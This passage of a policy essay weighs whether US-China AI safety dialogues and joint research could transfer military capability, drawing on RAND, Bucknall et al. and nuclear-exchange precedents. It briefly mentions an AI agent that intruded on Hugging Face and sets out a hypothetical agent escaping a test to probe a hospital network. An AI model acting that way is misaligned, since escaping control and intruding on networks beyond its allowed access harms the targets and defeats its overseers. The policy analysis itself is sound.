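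The incident supports Xiao's argument about accidents that look like attacks. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model had carried it out, and OpenAI publicly explained it five days later. If the agent had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether it was under American attack. A working incident channel could have shortened the wait.

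### Starting with less sensitive subjects

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, is more cautious about what the two countries should attempt. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) recommends that they start in less sensitive areas. On military matters, Sun says they should build on principles they already share, such as human control of nuclear weapons, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Sun sees more room for cooperation outside the military domain, in assessing risks such as loss of control over advanced systems and terrorists' use of AI.

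Xiao (2025) had proposed something similar in the response to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Each country would mark off the sensitive areas where cooperation is not feasible and stop expanding them. They could then cooperate in "low-sensitivity areas", which Xiao says include safety principles and best practices.

An American critic would answer that civil-military fusion is meant to erase the line between military and civilian subjects, so a subject isn't safe to share just because a Chinese scholar calls it "non-military". Sun's civilian list includes helping poorer countries catch up by promoting open-source technology and "the sharing of foundational algorithms", which could transfer far more than a discussion of risks would. Sun's stated reasons for caution also differ from the critics'. They concern low trust and the difficulty of verification, and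 have little to do with what the PLA might learn.

### Mutual interest and American intelligence

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, said the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust (*From Geneva*, Brookings podcast with Hass, July 2026). Both governments fear, for example, that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Edelman compared the talks with those of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow discussed security even though they were open adversaries.

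Mutual interest explains why both sides keep taking part, but it also brought Westinghouse and Beijing together, and it did not prevent the theft of the reactor designs. Edelman's other point, that Track II leaves governments "total deniability", does not stop information from leaking either, because a government can disown an idea its scholars floated and still keep any useful fact they brought home.

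Much of what participants say in defence of Track II responds to the criticism that the meetings are pointless, not to the civil-military fusion objection. Hass asked Edelman what he would tell people who doubt that anyone outside government can make a difference. The programme of Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) includes the question "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" Participants who are trying to show that the meetings achieve something have little reason to stress how little they transfer.

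Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends the talks on grounds that should appeal to people who see China as an adversary. In the July article by Chow, she warns that without talks Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese participants can learn about the United States in the same way. Still, there is some reason to think the United States might learn more than it reveals about military AI, since Schneider noted in 2025 that Washington had already published its policies while the group was still waiting for Beijing's.

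### Know-how and disclosure

The argument that dialogue transfers little capability comes mainly from Guest and Williams, two analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Neither Xiao nor Sun makes it outright in these essays, and Hass and Edelman did not make it in Geneva. In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Guest and Williams take the critics' worry seriously and try to identify subjects the two sides could discuss without giving much away.

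They separate two dangers. *Proliferation* is the spread of information about how to build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use abilities. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* is the spread of information about how strong a government's AI already is, against that government's wishes. A remark can pose one danger without the other. For example, mentioning that critical infrastructure relies on a fragile AI system would not help the other side build AI, but it would reveal a target to attack.

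Guest and Williams consider a subject to carry little risk of proliferation if people can discuss it without technical details that are not yet public, and little risk of disclosure if they can discuss it without non-public facts about what anyone's systems can do. Many subjects meet both conditions, including lessons from national regulation, red lines for AI development, and how AI might cause a catastrophe. Guest and Williams argue that even a conversation based entirely on published research can be worthwhile, because each side learns that the other has understood the danger.

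Guest and Williams acknowledge in their brief that a safe subject can easily become an unsafe one. If a participant reveals that a laboratory has begun to test for a particular dangerous ability, the others may infer that its newest model could have that ability. They may infer the same from a sudden tightening of safeguards. Guest and Williams also concede that talks would often be more productive if people could draw on unpublished findings, so keeping a dialogue as safe as possible usually makes it less useful.

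The brief also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Guest and Williams consider only what spreads through discussion of the agenda, and set aside the possibility that attending a meeting makes a participant easier to spy on. Someone who worries about Chinese intelligence would see the dinners and side conversations that Meserole credits with building trust as an opportunity for recruitment. Guest and Williams also acknowledge that many technical safety insights would probably spread at least some capability. They show that a careful dialogue can carry little risk, which is enough to refute the claim that every exchange helps the PLA, but they don't claim that existing dialogues have been that careful.

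### Optimism, conditions and a technical working group

Participants in Track II have a stake in its reputation because their access and funding depend on the belief that the meetings do some good. A scholar at a Chinese state university is also unlikely to criticise civil-military fusion in print. Track II participants also seem more hopeful than people who have negotiated with China for the US government. Kimmel asked six people involved in Track II work on AI safety and seven former officials to rate twelve topics for government talks. The Track II group thought progress more feasible on nearly every topic. The former officials gave better than even odds to only two, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Kimmel found the respondents mostly through personal contacts, and thirteen people are too few to prove anything. The poll also covered only hopes for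 progress, so it did not measure fears about what the PLA might gain.

Xiao's September essay will reassure the critics least. Xiao writes that the official dialogue would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Xiao is asking only for a change in timing, which is much less than the "chips for safety" bargain that Singer warned against. But if the two sides meet often enough, a pause before every meeting could slow new export controls.

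Xiao also asks for a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to exchange experience as the most advanced models develop, while the two countries try to converge on how to evaluate models and what testing to expect before release. This goes well beyond comparing published definitions, so the fact that the glossary did no harm doesn't show that the working group would be harmless. Guest and Williams think it is fairly safe to share technical details of some tests, such as those for abilities that would help an AI system evade human oversight. But they warn that a detailed account of how a developer checks a model for misuse might expose the model's design or training data, and so help others build a similar one.

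## Which safety exchanges could transfer capability

A phone call about an escaped AI agent and a year of joint research on how models work are both "cooperation on AI safety", but the PLA could learn far more from the research. To judge an exchange, an American official needs to know how safety knowledge can become useful to a military, and whether China could get the same knowledge some other way.

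### Four routes to military value

RAND describes four ways safety work could strengthen Chinese AI. The most direct is dual use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and its developer trains it to give answers that earn better ratings. Developers use this to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it works for whatever the raters reward. RAND's example is a model trained to follow Communist Party ideology. A military could also have staff officers rate a model's plans. This training can also improve a model's general performance, a by-product of safety work that researchers call a capability externality.

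Developers can also reuse a test as training material. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers write tasks and a way to score the results. A developer needs much the same tasks and scoring to train a model to do this well.

A third route is spillover from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main purpose is to give people better grounds for trusting AI, but RAND notes that in a few cases its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. One is H3, which Stanford researchers released in 2022. Interpretability researchers had found components in standard language models that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. The Stanford group used small tasks based on this behaviour to identify what a type of model that needs less computing power lacked, and then redesigned it. Efficiency does not make a model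 safer, but it helps developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips.

The reliability effect doesn't require AI to become more capable. A commander may refuse to use a system that fails unpredictably, but accept the same system once it fails less often. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot make good use of AI systems they cannot control, so unsolved safety problems may hold back capability itself. RAND fears that better safety could make China a stronger competitor, and also that the PLA might deploy AI that is only slightly safer and set off a crisis.

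This last effect is the hardest to guard against and to measure, because even a non-technical exchange about managing risk could contribute to it. RAND doesn't estimate the size of any of the four effects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, offers some indirect evidence. It found that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general capability gains would predict. Some safety work therefore seems separable from capability. But the review mostly shows that capability gains do little for safety, which doesn't settle the objection's concern about how much safety work improves capability.

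### Rating four kinds of joint research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four risks of cooperating on different subjects. Its 22 authors include Singer and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Joint work might advance the most capable AI anywhere or help a rival catch up. It might also expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

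They rated four areas of research against these dangers:

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
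| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as common standards for reporting AI incidents, were rated safest because writing them mostly means codifying what everyone already knows. Bucknall and colleagues see the main danger as political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to their own advantage.

Verification means checking a claim about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The parties can agree beforehand on what to check, just as the Open Skies Treaty set the resolution of sensors on observation flights. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its security works. A partner who helped design the checks might also build in a way to cheat, though publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make this harder.

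Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster meant for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, carry a subtler risk because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques may also improve its ordinary work. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests concerning biological or nuclear weapons may also require knowledge that governments keep secret.

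Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols, though they don't think rivals must avoid the other two. Their ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. They did not weigh the risks against the benefits, and they left out interpretability. More importantly, they mention only in passing that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. They rate protocols by whether a rival gains new knowledge, but a military could become readier to use AI by applying what it already knows more carefully, so a "minimal" rating doesn't rule out RAND's worry about seatbelts and brakes.

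Other work supports treating tests with more caution than protocols. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on forecasting what larger models will be able to do would also advance dual-use capabilities, which could offset its safety benefits.

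### Permissive action links

Governments faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, citing a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

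Washington decided differently about Pakistan. According to RAND, US policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control over them, increasing the overall danger.

China also asked for the locks. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, brought the request back to Washington after visiting China's test site in the early 1980s. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, and his colleagues there suspected that Russia might have helped China instead. If they were right, the refusal only delayed China's access to the technology, and Russia rather than the United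 States gained the contact with China.

The Soviet case supports sharing safety ideas that can be explained without explaining the weapon. In the Pakistani case, US officials took something like the reliability effect seriously enough to withhold a safety device. Washington treated the two cases differently largely because it expected the receivers to behave differently. Likewise, helping the PLA make its AI more dependable would mostly prevent accidents if the PLA will deploy it regardless, but could speed up deployment if doubts about reliability are holding the PLA back. The contract notices that McFaul and colleagues studied show that the PLA is already buying a wide range of AI, but it may still hesitate to trust those systems in battle.

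RAND also concludes that earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union, while the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. That is a reason to start talking before a crisis, but no one has to share technology at the first meeting.

### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

The closest precedent is a programme in which American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with their Chinese counterparts. It began in July 1994, when a State Department official asked the Energy Department to establish scientific contacts with China (Prindle 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). The Chinese scientists also wanted to collaborate on basic physics and the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the work to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and an interagency group supervised it. In June 1998,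 the two sides demonstrated in Beijing how to combine modern methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

The programme ended a year later, when China broke off contact with the laboratories after a House committee under Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a reply from the Livermore weapons laboratory, rejected the suggestion that the scientists had met without controls. When the two sides tried to resume a few years later, a Chinese general asked the US government to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the George W. Bush administration could agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial.

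An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the US intelligence community. Hecker reports that the panel found China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It did not clear the laboratory contacts, but it noted their potential value and asked for a separate assessment of them. The documents that raised the alarm reached the CIA in 1995, so the programme's joint projects, which started only in 1997, cannot have been the source. Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, but the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos remain unproven.

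Critics of exchange could find better evidence in Hecker's praise for Chinese science. He believes China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in what they knew about particular weapons. Good research habits stay useful long after facts about a design go out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory on a model close to the American one, with experiments tied closely to computer simulations. Checking documents for secrets would not catch this sort of learning. But much of it came from published work and from scientists who had trained at American universities, so ending the laboratory programme did little to stop it.

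Safety knowledge also seems to have crossed from China's civilian sector to its military, much as the civil-military fusion objection predicts. After 1999 the Americans worked mainly with a civilian institute, and Hecker believes that China's weapons sites then learned better security practices from it. But he is defending a programme he helped create, and he admits that Americans cannot tell how much the weapons sites adopted, because they lost direct contact with them. Washington wanted this transfer because poorly guarded plutonium endangers everyone.

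The United States also learned from visits to China's test site. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, says visitors gathered facts about the depth and geology of the tunnels that later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

### What China can get without an exchange

The Arms Control Association reported that Beijing denied the Cox Report's charges and argued that open sources already contained ample information on American nuclear weapons. The Jeremiah panel's findings make that a poor defence in the nuclear case, but the argument that the information is already public is much stronger for AI safety.

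AI researchers publish much of what they find. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on human feedback by a team at Peking University as an example of how safety training can improve performance, so Chinese researchers already know the technique. Scientists from the two countries also already work together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and remained so through 2022, though most of those papers had no foreign author.

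Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are another source of capability. The PLA can run them on its own computers, retrain them and study how they work. Chinese companies can also learn from closed American models by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". If the accusation is right, distillation probably transfers far more capability to China than a conversation about testing could.

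Kimmel lists distillation and the spread of open-weight models among the complaints of Beijing's critics. Both are fair grounds for distrust, but cancelling a safety dialogue would not stop either.

These other channels leave out unpublished methods, failed experiments and the judgement that researchers acquire by working together. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. This is a good reason to protect an unpublished way of making models more efficient, but not to avoid discussing a published safety policy, which China can already read.

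### Three exchanges compared

Suppose that an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and begins probing the network of a Chinese hospital. Washington sends Beijing an incident notice with the time, the addresses the agent worked from and the likely damage, and explains that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company has shut the agent down. Some of this is not yet public, though the hospital's logs would contain part of it. The PLA could infer that the company has an agent capable of such an intrusion and failed to contain it. That is useful intelligence, but it would not help the PLA build its own agent.

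The notice makes Beijing less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. This benefit is also a large part of the case for talks in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). A more likely failure is that the notice goes unanswered. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the PLA did not take the US defence secretary's call on a crisis line.

Telling Beijing that an AI system failed is much safer than helping a Chinese developer find out why its own system failed, so an incident notice becomes riskier if it grows into a joint investigation. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed, and Loral engineers helped review the cause. US officials later concluded that China had gained a significant benefit in the reliability of its rockets and, by extension, its ballistic missiles. Loral paid a $14 million fine in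 2002.

The risk of sharing testing practices depends on how much detail the two sides exchange. Two institutes might tell each other when they test a model, who reviews the results and what score would delay its release. Several American developers already publish policies of this kind, and a Chinese government think tank has published safety commitments signed by leading Chinese companies. The PLA could use the same procedures to decide which AI systems to accept from its suppliers. That would make its systems more reliable, but probably only slightly, given how much is already public.

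The institutes could transfer capability if they shared unpublished tests of dangerous abilities, along with the scoring software and the best techniques for drawing those abilities out. A developer working for the PLA could then train a model against the tests and measure its progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals concentrate on subjects like these.

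In a joint interpretability project, researchers from both countries might spend a year studying how models represent knowledge, sharing code, trained models and early results. They would probably publish their main findings at the end. The PLA could read the published findings anyway, but the Chinese team would have them months earlier and would better understand how to build on them. Most findings would probably have no military use. A few might lead to a more efficient model design, or to a way to find hidden faults in a model before putting it into a weapon.

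The civil-military fusion objection is strongest for a joint research project, because the PLA could demand the project's files and consult its Chinese researchers. The team could reduce the risk by studying only models that anyone can download and by publishing its results as it went along. That would remove most of the head start the PLA could gain, though the Chinese researchers would keep whatever they had learned from working with the Americans.
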